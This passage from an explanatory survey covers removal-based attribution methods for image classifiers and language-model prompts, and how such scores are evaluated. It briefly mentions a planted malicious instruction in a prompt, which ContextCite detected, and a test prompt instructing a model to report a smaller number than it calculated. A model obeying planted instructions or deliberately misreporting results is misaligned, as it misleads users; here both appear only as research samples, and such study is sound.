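A search that adds one region at a time can still miss regions that matter only together. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* by choosing a better starting set. They divided each image into about 64 regions, called superpixels, which can form more than four billion sets of eight. Their method, TRACE, tries 32 random sets of eight, makes the regions in the seven best sets more likely to appear in the next round, and repeats this for five rounds. A greedy search then orders the regions, adding whichever one raises the probability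 most at each step.

They measured the average probability of the class as regions appeared in this order (insertion, where higher is better) and as they disappeared in the same order (deletion, where lower is better). On CLIP ViT-L/14, a model trained on images and text, TRACE raised the insertion score from 0.843 to 0.868 and needed fewer model runs in total than greedy search alone. On two other networks, insertion improved less and deletion got worse:

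| Network and search | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN101, greedy | 0.668 | 0.046 |
| CLIP RN101, TRACE then greedy | 0.685 | 0.072 |
| ResNet-101, greedy | 0.841 | 0.130 |
| ResNet-101, TRACE then greedy | 0.848 | 0.142 |

TRACE chose its starting sets only by how well they preserved the prediction, which may explain the worse deletion scores. As with the dog's eyes, keeping a set can preserve the prediction even when removing that set doesn't change it.

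The method helps only if it starts from a good set. In a test on 100 images, greedy search alone had an insertion score of 0.839. Starting from random sets lowered the score to about 0.826, and starting from optimised continuous masks lowered it to 0.812–0.821.

Gu and colleagues also used TRACE to correct two models that answer questions about images and sometimes report objects that are not there. Showing the models only a small set of selected regions corrected 255 of 270 wrong answers for one model and 288 of 300 for the other. The models could therefore reach the right answer from part of the image, but this doesn't establish why they were wrong before. Hiding most of an image might by itself make a model less likely to report an object, so a comparison with randomly chosen regions would make the result easier to interpret. TRACE also requires the analyst to choose the number of regions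 in advance, and it cannot guarantee the best set.

### Several explanations or none

The same prediction often has more than one minimal set. For the web page whose explanation included "welcome", "enter" and "adult", Martens and Provost found another set of six words in which "erotica" replaced "enter". Someone who sees only the first set might conclude that "enter" was essential. With the linear model, SEDC found an average of 25 explanations per page, even though it stopped extending its search once it had ten.

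The evidence on how many images have more than one minimal set does not fit together well. Shitole and colleagues report an average of about two minimal sets per image if the sets share no patches and about five if they may share one. Yet their breakdown by image shows only one set for 79% of images in the first case and 59% in the second, which is hard to reconcile with those averages. A later review, *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), reports that about 30% of images have more than one set when one shared patch is allowed.

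Several sets explain a prediction more fully than one, but they give the reader more to take in. Shitole and colleagues arranged them in a diagram that shows how the network's confidence falls as patches are removed. In a study with 100 participants, those who saw the diagram were significantly better than those who saw ordinary heat maps at predicting which of two partly covered images the network would classify more confidently. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) also collects as many minimal sets as its search can find for each image.

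Other predictions have no short explanation. With the linear model, 16% of the web pages had no explanation of 30 words or fewer, either because many words each provided weak evidence or because there was a lot of strong evidence. About 20% of the images required removing between 11 and all 49 patches. A list of 40 words that must all be removed explains little, though an attribution method could still score the features in these cases.

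The approach also works only when removing words can change the prediction. If a page is classified as harmless because it contains no sign of adult content, removing words will not make it adult. Martens and Provost therefore focus on explaining why a page received the adult label. They could still explain all 46 adult pages that the linear model had missed, because those pages contained evidence of adult content that harmless words had outweighed. Removing "watch" and "bikini" from one of these pages was enough to change its class to adult.

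Even when the class changes, the size of the removed set depends on how far the original score was from the cutoff. In one case, removing seven words lowered the score from 0.229 to −0.002, so a slightly lower cutoff could have required removing an eighth. A short explanation may mean that the model relied on a few strong features or that the decision was close. The class can also change because the altered input is unlike the training data, and a search that tries thousands of alterations has many chances to find such an input.

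## Long prompts and generated text

A language model that answers questions about documents outputs text instead of a number, and each run takes far more computation than a small classifier's. The company that owns the model may also withhold its gradients and even its probabilities. The basic procedure still works. If a model reads a contract and answers that Illinois law applies, an analyst can delete a clause and check whether the model still gives that answer. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) call the task of finding which parts of the context led to an answer "context attribution".

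Context attribution looks for the text that caused a model's statement, whereas citation looks for text that supports it. If the model misreads a sentence and writes something false, nothing in the documents supports the false statement, but removing the misread sentence should make the model less likely to generate it.

### Choosing a number to watch

Most methods keep the original answer fixed and measure how probable it remains when the prompt changes. A language model gives each token a probability based on the text before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The answer's probability is then 0.36. If removing a sentence from the prompt lowers the last token's probability to 0.1, the answer's probability falls to 0.072. Its natural logarithm falls from −1.02 to −2.63, and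 the sentence's score is the size of this drop, 1.61. The model doesn't have to generate new text, because one run over the prompt and the fixed answer gives all the token probabilities.

Researchers use several versions of this number. The log-probability of a long answer is a large negative number, so some divide it by the number of tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use log-odds, the scale behind the weight of evidence, because a linear model fits an unbounded number better than a probability. They can also explain one statement in an answer by measuring the probability of that statement alone, given the text before it. Keeping the earlier text can hide a cause, because if the first sentence of the answer already mentions Illinois, a second mention stays likely even when the clause is removed from the contract.

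Measuring the effect of a removal on one fixed wording is also too narrow, since the model may give the same answer in other words. The alternative is to let the model write a new answer and measure how similar it is to the original. Picov and Goru (2026) object in *RoPE-LIME* that this adds noise, because a small change to the prompt can lead to very different text.

If only the final result matters, the analyst can count how often it changes, which requires no probabilities. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) does this for a puzzle about workers. The prompt has three parts: the size of the puzzle and the workers' rates, a request to convert the units, and an instruction to report a smaller number than the calculated one. The model answered five times without each part. Removing the unit conversion changed all five answers, and removing the instruction changed none. Removing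 the size and the rates changed only one, because the model then gave small, generic numbers that mostly matched its usual answer of 1. The count therefore gave a low score to facts that the calculation needed.

### One prompt in three sizes of unit

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens and consists of five retrieved documents with eight sentences each. Besides one run on the original prompt, removal takes:

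| Unit | Number of units | Each one alone | Every pair | Every subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 1,000 | 1,000 | 499,500 | about 10³⁰¹ |
| Sentence | 40 | 40 | 780 | about 1.1 trillion |
| Document | 5 | 5 | 10 | 32 |

If each run takes one second, removing the tokens of a 1,000-token prompt one at a time takes about 17 minutes, and removing its 40 sentences one at a time takes 40 seconds. If the prompt contains five documents, treating each as one unit makes the problem as small as the tabular problems of 2010. Running all 32 combinations of documents takes 32 seconds and gives exact Shapley values and every interaction between documents, but it only shows which documents mattered, not which parts of them.

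Longer prompts raise the cost twice over, because there are more units to remove and each run has more text to process. According to Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, a model with P parameters needs about 2P arithmetic operations per token. Removing each of N sentences with T tokens then takes about

2 × P × T × N × (N − 1)

operations, so a prompt twice as long costs about four times as much. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 trillion operations for a single run on 1,000 tokens.

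### Fitting scores to a few dozen random removals

ContextCite, a method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, applies the LIME procedure to a prompt, usually with sentences as units. It creates 32 to 256 altered prompts by removing random sentences, records the log-odds of the original answer for each, and uses Lasso to fit a linear model with one weight per sentence. Unlike LIME, it samples every subset of sentences with equal probability and weights all the altered prompts equally, regardless of how much text was removed.

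In one example, the method used 32 runs on a prompt of 98 sentences about Antarctica. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 results, because infinitely many sets of weights fit equally well. Lasso favors solutions with few non-zero weights, which makes it a good choice if few sentences matter. Here two sentences accounted for nearly all of the change, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, suggests that if only s of n units matter, the number of runs should grow roughly as s × log n.

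Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on questions and news summaries with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 runs, it identified influential sentences at least as well as one-at-a-time removal, attention weights and gradients. It also ranked a planted malicious instruction first in more than 95% of cases, though this is an easy case for a sparse method because one sentence controls the answer.

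*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also reports that linear models often predict the effect of removals well, even though they leave out interactions. *Tokengeist* (2026) applied ContextCite to conversations with AI agents, which had a median of 77 sentences, using 64 runs for each conversation. It notes that the fit is underdetermined and returns only a small set of non-zero weights. An underdetermined fit does not by itself make the scores wrong, since the Antarctica example had even fewer runs per sentence. The scores become unreliable when more sentences matter than the runs can distinguish.

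Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, use earlier results to choose each subset of sentences. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler has to learn which slot machines pay best while playing them. Their method, CAMAB, starts with a normal distribution for each sentence's weight. In each round it draws a weight for every sentence, runs the model on the sentences whose drawn weight is positive, and updates the distributions. Sentences with uncertain weights are kept in some rounds and removed in others, while those that clearly help are kept in most.

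They compared the methods on 10,000 examples from each of three datasets. The table shows how far the average log-probability of the answer fell when they removed the top-ranked sentence, after 40 runs with Llama-3.1-8B:

| Dataset | CAMAB | SHAP | ContextCite | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions) | 0.521 | 0.475 | 0.429 | 0.024 |
| TyDi QA (questions) | 0.596 | 0.596 | 0.429 | 0.069 |
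| CNN/DailyMail (summaries) | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.358 | 0.073 |

CAMAB and SHAP estimated their scores from the same kind of number that the test measured, while ContextCite used log-odds, which may partly explain why it scored lower. CAMAB assumes that the combined effect of several sentences is the sum of their separate effects. Pan and colleagues warn that it can settle on a poor solution if it stops exploring too early, and that other methods may do better when many runs are possible. CAMAB also needs token log-probabilities, which many but not all commercial services provide.

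### Making one-at-a-time removal cheaper

AttriBoT keeps the simple score from removing one sentence and reduces the work in three ways.

The first way to reduce the computation is to reuse earlier results. A language model processes text from left to right, so removing sentence 30 doesn't affect its internal results for the first 29 sentences. Storing those results saves about half of the arithmetic without changing the scores, apart from rounding. In practice, this made the calculation 1.6 times faster.

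The second is to search paragraphs before sentences. AttriBoT removes each paragraph in turn, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and then removes one sentence at a time from the shortened prompt. For the 1,000-token example, it could test the five documents and then the eight sentences of the highest-scoring one. This takes 15 runs instead of 41, including one on the full prompt and one on the shortened prompt, and the later runs process only about 200 tokens each. The method assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, the correlation between the two was 0.97.

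The third is to use a smaller model from the same family, which only has to estimate the probability of the answer that the large model wrote. On HotpotQA, the scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.88. The small model can also select sentences for the large one to check. The ten sentences that the 8-billion-parameter model ranked highest included 85% of those with unusually high scores in the large model.

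Combining these steps made the calculation more than 300 times faster, and scoring the prompt took about a thirtieth as long as generating the answer. With the same amount of compute, AttriBoT's scores were closer to the exact ones than those from ContextCite, attention or gradients. The comparison somewhat favours AttriBoT, because the other methods aren't designed to reproduce one-at-a-time removal. Like one-at-a-time removal, AttriBoT can also miss redundant evidence. If two paragraphs both state the answer, its search may discard both.

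In November 2026, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues proved in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that the number of runs does not have to grow with the length of the prompt, under a condition called stability. Their method removes a token gradually by reducing the model's attention to it from full strength to zero. The output then changes smoothly, so a Taylor series around the complete prompt can approximate it. One backward pass gives the first-order term for every token. The method estimates the higher-order terms by changing all tokens at once in random directions. It then removes the tokens with the largest expected errors one by one to get their exact scores.

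For an error of ε, the number of runs is on the order of

√(log(1/ε)) / ε

or n, if n is smaller. For an error of 0.01, this expression is about 215, whether the prompt has a thousand tokens or a million. The actual number of runs also depends on a constant factor, and each run takes more work than an ordinary one. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no method limited to the same kinds of measurement can do fundamentally better.

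Stability means that the higher terms of the series shrink quickly and that their total size does not grow with the prompt. It is a milder form of sparsity in which many tokens can have small effects but only a limited number can have large ones. The experiment used a model with 1 billion parameters and a single prompt with 12 short texts, one of which contained the answer. The terms shrank over the four orders measured. Liaw and colleagues describe the test as a proof of concept and note that removing 12 texts directly may be faster. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so it cannot be used on closed models.

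### Explaining a closed model with an open one

GPT-4o mini is closed, so Picov and Goru's method, RoPE-LIME, uses a smaller open model, Qwen-8B, to explain its answers. GPT-4o mini writes an answer once, and Qwen-8B then calculates how probable that answer is with parts of the prompt masked. RoPE-LIME fits a weighted linear model, as LIME does, but measures each masked prompt's distance from the original using Qwen-8B's representations of the tokens and their positions.

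Researchers compared RoPE-LIME with gSMILE, an earlier method that sends every altered prompt to the closed model and compares the new text with the old. For 50 short quiz questions, they marked the five most influential words by hand and allowed 60 altered prompts per question. The F1 score, which combines the share of marked words a method finds with the share of its choices that are correct, was 0.51 for RoPE-LIME and 0.37 for gSMILE. On another measure, where random ranking gives 0.5, RoPE-LIME scored only 0.56 and gSMILE 0.43.

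On HotpotQA, the RoPE-LIME paper compared its sampling with one-at-a-time removal, using sentences as units and running both on the open model. For questions with 9 to 11 sentences, the F1 score was 0.46 with the sampling and 0.27 with one-at-a-time removal. The paper chose the best sampling settings for each length on the same questions, which favours its method.

The scores describe how Qwen-8B reacts to an answer written by GPT-4o mini, and none of these tests shows that they also describe GPT-4o mini itself. People marked the correct words and sentences without knowing what either model had used. AttriBoT's high correlations come from models in the same family, so they are weak evidence for two unrelated models. Removing a few parts of the prompt and rerunning GPT-4o mini would be a useful check.

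### Finding interactions without 2ⁿ runs

All of these methods give each unit one score, so they can't represent interactions like the one in "not interesting". Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", where the praise comes from "never" and "fails" together. In a simplified version, a model outputs +1 for praise and −1 for criticism:

| Words kept | Output |
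|---|---|
| "never" and "fails" | +1 |
| "fails" only | −1 |
| "never" only | −1 |
| neither | +1 |

Removing either word alone lowers the output by 2, so each word scores +2. The Shapley value averages each word's effect over both orders of adding the two words. The first word added lowers the output by 2 and the second raises it by 2, so both words get zero. A shorter description is that the output equals (−1) to the power of the number of missing words, so it changes sign with each word removed.

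SPEX writes the output of any model as a sum of such terms, known as a Fourier transform:

f(removed inputs) = Σ F(K) × (−1)^(number of removed inputs in K)

The sum covers every set K of inputs, and the coefficient F(K) gives the strength of that set's term. In the example, the coefficient for "never" and "fails" together is 1 and all others are zero. There are 2ⁿ coefficients, and calculating all of them takes 2ⁿ runs. But if only about a hundred are large, SPEX can find them as follows:

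1. Run the model on 256 altered inputs, chosen so that a short calculation sorts the 2ⁿ coefficients into 256 groups and gives the sum of each group. If 100 large coefficients fall into the groups at random, about 68 of them are the only large one in their group.
2. Flip a fixed selection of inputs in all 256 versions, removing those that were present and restoring those that were absent. Run the model again. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the flipped inputs.
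3. Repeat step 2 with other selections until the pattern of signs identifies the set.
4. Do all of this for three different groupings. Subtract each identified coefficient from its group in the other two, which may leave another large one alone there, and continue until no more appear.

Step 3 works as follows for eight words, numbered 0 to 7. The first selection flips words 4 to 7, the second flips 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the third flips the odd numbers. If a coefficient belongs to a single word and changes sign the first and third times but not the second, the pattern is 101, binary for 5, so it belongs to word 5. Three selections are enough for eight words and ten for 1,000. For sets of several words, SPEX uses an error-correcting code, the kind used to protect messages from noise. SPEX then needs about 5 × log₂ n selections and can identify a set if its size plus the number of wrong signs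 is at most five.

For the 1,000-token prompt, this takes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 runs instead of 10³⁰¹. For the 40 sentences, it takes 27,648 runs. At one second per run, the token version would take about 12 hours if the runs were done one after another, but they can all be done in parallel.

Kang and colleagues measured how well the recovered terms predicted the model's output for new random removals. The table gives the share of the variation explained, R², where 1 is perfect:

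| Input | Model | SPEX | Best linear method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | DistilBERT | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Film reviews, 256–511 words | DistilBERT | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | DistilBERT | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Passages with questions, 512–1,023 words | Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.63 | 0.53 |

SPEX was better in every row, but its accuracy fell on longer reviews. Random removal also deletes about half the words, so these figures mainly describe how the models treat texts with half their words missing. An interaction that explains the models' output on those texts well may matter less in the complete text.

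The interactions can still suggest why a model made a mistake. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model answered wrongly 92% of the time. SPEX found that a combination of four words ("trolley" twice, "pulling" and "lever") pushed the model towards the wrong answer, perhaps because they are associated with the famous original problem.

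*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs further by using a second regularity. When a set of inputs has a large coefficient, the sets with one input fewer usually do too. In samples of film reviews and captioned images, this was true of more than 80% of those smaller sets. ProxySPEX runs the model on random removals and trains boosted decision trees to predict the output. It then calculates the coefficients from the trees without running the language model again. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy.

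On film reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. Butler and colleagues tested budgets of 2 to 8 times n × log₂ n, where n is the number of inputs, on texts of up to 512 words. The 40 sentences would need about 430 to 1,700 runs at those budgets. A prompt of 1,000 tokens would need about 20,000 to 80,000, so the savings over SPEX are less certain at that length.

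The method does worse when interactions are sparse but don't follow this pattern, as in the simplified "never fails" model. That model's average output is zero whether or not "never" is present, and the same is true of "fails", so splitting on either word alone doesn't improve a decision tree's fit.

### When the evidence is repeated or spread out

These methods work best when a few parts of the prompt decide the answer, such as one clause in a contract or two facts that the model must combine. They have more trouble with repeated evidence. Suppose k sentences all state the answer, and the model's output is 1 if at least one of them remains and 0 otherwise. A linear fit to random removals scores each sentence by the average difference it makes to the output. A sentence makes a difference only if all the other copies are gone, which happens with probability (1/2)^(k−1) when each sentence is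 removed independently half the time.

| Copies of the answer | One-at-a-time removal | Linear fit to random removals | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

With ten copies, Lasso would probably set all ten weights to zero. The Fourier transform isn't sparse, because each of the 1,023 non-empty combinations of copies has a nonzero coefficient, with a size of about 0.001. An input with only ten relevant sentences can therefore break the sparsity assumption behind SPEX.

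Low scores throughout can also mean that the model learned the answer in training, a case that *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) examines. Running the model once more without any of the documents can help to distinguish the two explanations. If the answer stays likely, the model didn't need the documents, but if it becomes unlikely, more than one part of them provided the evidence.

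A different problem arises when the evidence is spread out. The tone of a long review may depend slightly on hundreds of words, but a sparse method keeps only the strongest. In such cases, the number of relevant units, s, grows with the length of the text, and so does the number of runs.

The evidence for sparsity is weaker than it looks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that few sentences were relevant to a typical statement, even in long prompts, but they counted a sentence as relevant only if removing it alone changed the answer's probability at least twofold. That test misses repeated evidence, because removing one copy leaves the others in place. Most of these studies also use HotpotQA, whose questions people can answer from a few marked sentences. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also reports sparse interactions in language models, but sparsity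 in one kind of task doesn't guarantee it in another, such as comparing ten news reports of the same event, which are likely to repeat each other.

### Contracts of several thousand words

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Focus-LIME*, tried to find the decisive words in legal contracts and scientific papers, using GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. They first applied LIME to all the words at once, with 1,000 altered versions of each document. Removing the words LIME ranked highest didn't lower the probability of the answer at all. The scores were mostly noise because there were many more words than altered versions. One of the contracts had 6,000 words.

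Focus-LIME therefore narrows the search first. A smaller model scores the paragraphs, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and then does the same with their sentences. The large model runs only on versions of the document that vary the words in the remaining sentences and leave the rest unchanged. Removing the 100 highest-ranked words lowered the probability of GPT-4o's answer by an average of 0.75 for the contracts and 0.41 for the scientific papers. Using the large model for the narrowing as well gave similar results but required running it more times. Lawyers had marked the relevant passages in the contracts, and when Focus-LIME selected twice as many words as they had, its selection included 91% of theirs.

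This is the longest document in these studies with scores for single words, but the large model scored only the words in the selected passages. If the small model discards a passage that the large one relied on, the later steps can't recover it. Without such a selection, the most words any method scored was 2,047, in SPEX's test on film reviews. The real number may be lower, because DistilBERT normally accepts at most 512 tokens and may not have received the later words. Inputs in SPEX's tests on a generative model had at most 1,023 words, whereas current language models accept prompts of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

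## How the scores are tested

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko could check their scores in 2008 because they had written the rules behind their artificial tables. Researchers have no such rule for photographs or documents, because the network learns its own from data. If they knew which inputs the network relied on, they would not need attribution scores. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, call this a paradox, since judging an explanation requires the knowledge of the model that the explanation should provide.

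People can mark the relevant part of an image instead. One test in *RISE*, the pointing game, counts a hit if a method's highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box that people drew around the object. As with the hand-marked malaria parasites, a miss may mean only that the network relied on something else, such as the road under a car. Researchers therefore often test scores by removing inputs a second time and watching the model's output.

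### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test in *RISE* has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels by their scores, highest first.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with a constant colour and run the model.
3. Continue down the ranking until the whole image is gone, recording the probability of the class at each step.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and measure the area under the curve.

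A small area is good because it means the probability fell quickly. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good in that test.

Suppose a photograph of a dog has four regions: the left half of the face, the right half, the body and the grass. The network's probability for "dog" is 0.8 if at least one half of the face is visible, plus 0.2 if the body is visible. One method ranks the regions left face, right face, body, grass. Another ranks the body second, ahead of the right face.

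| Regions removed or restored | Deletion, right face second | Deletion, body second | Insertion, right face second | Insertion, body second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Area under the curve** | **0.425** | **0.575** | **0.775** | **0.825** |

Both rankings are correct, but the deletion test gives the first a better score because the probability drops sharply only when both halves of the face are gone. The insertion test gives the second a better score because the right half adds nothing once the left half is visible.

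A catalogue of evaluation measures by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, points out that inserting from the top of a ranking is equivalent to deleting from the bottom, because both produce the same partly covered images in opposite order. This holds only if both tests use the same replacement value, and the tests in *RISE* use different ones. The insertion test uses blur because an oval patch of restored pixels on a plain background can look like a balloon. The deletion test doesn't, because blurring a small region removes too little when a good network can fill in the detail from the surroundings.

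### When the test repeats the method

A deletion test repeats the operation that produced the scores. Its first step removes the top-scored input and measures the drop in the prediction, which is how one-at-a-time removal computes its scores. No other method can do better at that step if the replacement value is the same. If the network reacts to the grey square used as the replacement, that reaction raises the score and then makes the test appear to confirm it.

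Results in *DECAF* (You, 2026) suggest how much this can matter. The paper compared several methods' rankings of image parts with the measured effect of changing each part. On ImageNet photographs, the test deleted patches in the same way as KernelSHAP and one-at-a-time removal had done to compute their scores. On FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images, the test replaced parts of the bird differently. The table gives the average rank correlations:

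| Method | Different replacement (FunnyBirds) | Same deletion (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| One-at-a-time removal | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| DECAF, nine stages | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| RISE | 0.30 | 0.18 |

KernelSHAP scored best of these methods when the test deleted inputs the way KernelSHAP does, and among the worst when it deleted them differently. The tests also used different images, so the deletion method may not explain the whole change.

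Cai and colleagues cite work by Wang and Wang showing that a method can also optimise the deletion score directly, by searching for the removal order that makes the prediction fall fastest. That order need not reflect how the model treats an ordinary image. Explainers trained on deletion curves have the same advantage on this test.

Using a different replacement value in the test removes the shared error, but the result then depends on which value the tester picks, as *Back to the Baseline* found. The result also depends on the order of removal. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) compared integrated gradients with two of its variants, and the ranking of the three changed depending on whether the test removed the most or least relevant pixels first.

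### Remove and retrain

A fall in a deletion test can mean that the removed pixels were informative or that the altered image was unlike the training data. To separate the two, Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute attribution scores for every image in the training and test sets.
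2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Do this five times for each method and percentage, and average the results.

The lower the accuracy, the better the method, because the new network has had every chance to get used to the gaps.

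An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from the images being unlike those the network was trained on, rather than from lost information.

By this measure, the popular methods of plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a modified gradient) did worse than choosing pixels at random, on three collections of photographs and at every percentage. They were also no better than a filter that marks edges without using the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from 15 noisy copies of the image, did far better than random.

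Hooker and colleagues did not test any removal-based methods with ROAR. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) tested one, the fixed-area masks of Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi. On the small photographs in CIFAR-10, these masks and Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method. With DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

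### A different model

ROAR trains a new network for every test, so its result may not apply to the network that the scores describe. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, more than how well it explains a particular model. For the model that predicts height from the left foot alone, a correct explanation gives all the credit to the left foot. If we remove that column and retrain, the new model uses the right foot and is just as accurate, so ROAR would rate the correct explanation as worthless.

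Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the original one and that redundant features can make a good explanation look bad. They argue that when accuracy does fall, the removed inputs were very probably informative to the original model too. They tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which depended on the answer. They ranked the other 12 as most important, which is the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as these 12 were removed, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone.

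This example also supports the objection. All 16 features contained the same random disturbance. A linear model fitted by least squares gives weight to the 12 "uninformative" features because it can use them to subtract the disturbance from the other four, so the original model did rely on them. A retrained model can cancel the disturbance using the four informative features alone, so ROAR correctly identified which features were informative but missed the original model's reliance on the other 12.

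Cai and colleagues found another reason for the poor results. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so pixels with large negative scores remain. These pixels may show part of the object and have negative scores only because they are even stronger evidence for a similar class. A retrained network can use them to recognise the object. Cai and colleagues therefore propose keeping the highest-scoring pixels and removing the rest. One version of their test retrains only the network's last layer, to stay closer to the original model, and is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

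In small-scale experiments by Cai and colleagues, all three gradient methods did worse than random under ROAR. When they kept the top 10% of pixels instead, integrated gradients came first on all three datasets. They count this in favour of the new tests, because theory predicts that integrated gradients should win. But ROAR's results had cast doubt on that prediction, so the prediction cannot be used to decide which test is right. The new tests did not always confirm it either, since integrated gradients did hardly better than random on Swin-T, an image transformer.

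### What the shape of a hole reveals

The outline of the removed pixels can distort ROAR's scores. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation method identifies the object's pixels as important, and ROAR covers them. The retrained network can then answer correctly from the position of the covered area, so its accuracy stays high and the good method gets a bad score.

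Rong and colleagues express this using mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If C is the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ the altered image, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test should measure. The second is the information the mask reveals about the class. The third is the information about the class that the mask would still add once the altered image is known. If every removed pixel has the same special colour, the altered image already shows the mask, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the second.

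The ROAD test ("remove and debias") fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes it harder for a network to tell which pixels were removed. With this filling, the rankings of explanation methods depended less on the order in which pixels were removed. Retraining also hardly changed the results, so ROAD skips it and tests the original network, saving up to 99% of the computation. This relies on the filled images being ordinary enough for that network to handle.

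*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) found that rankings still disagreed under ROAD. It ranked eight methods in four cases, which combined two datasets, two networks and both removal orders.

Both tests also give blurry maps better scores. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) smoothed attribution maps before testing them. Smoothing uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. They traced this to the shape of the removed area. Networks retrained on bird photographs were 71% accurate with a random half of the pixels removed, but only 28% accurate with one random rectangle of the same size removed. When scattered pixels are removed, neighbours with nearly the same content remain, while a rectangle can remove a bird's whole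 head. A method that scores large patches therefore has an advantage whether or not it finds the right ones.

Deletion, insertion and ROAR remain in use. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends that maps made with RISE be evaluated with one of these tests, compared with other attribution methods and checked against regions marked by experts.

### What a score cannot reveal

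Another test is whether the scores answer a practical question, such as whether a higher income would help a loan applicant. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large class of methods cannot guarantee a better answer than guessing.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction for the replacement values, which is the efficiency axiom of the Shapley value. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

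The proof also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value, with some replacement values outside the range the question covers. It further assumes that the set of possible models includes ones that combine any behaviour near the present value with straight-line pieces further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models do not.

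An invented example with one feature shows why the guarantee fails. An applicant earns 30,000, and half of the replacement values are 10,000 and half are 50,000. Two models give these chances of approval:

| Income | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20% | 50% |
| 30,000 (the applicant) | 50% | 50% |
| 31,000 | 52% | 48% |
| 50,000 | 60% | 30% |
| **Average at the replacement values** | **40%** | **40%** |
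| **Score of income** | **+10** | **+10** |

A small rise in income helps under model 1 and hurts under model 2, but the score is the same. Completeness makes the score depend on the model's outputs at 10,000 and 50,000, and a flexible model can have any outputs there without changing its behaviour near 30,000. One-at-a-time removal gives the same +10 with a single feature and has the same problem, although it isn't complete in general.

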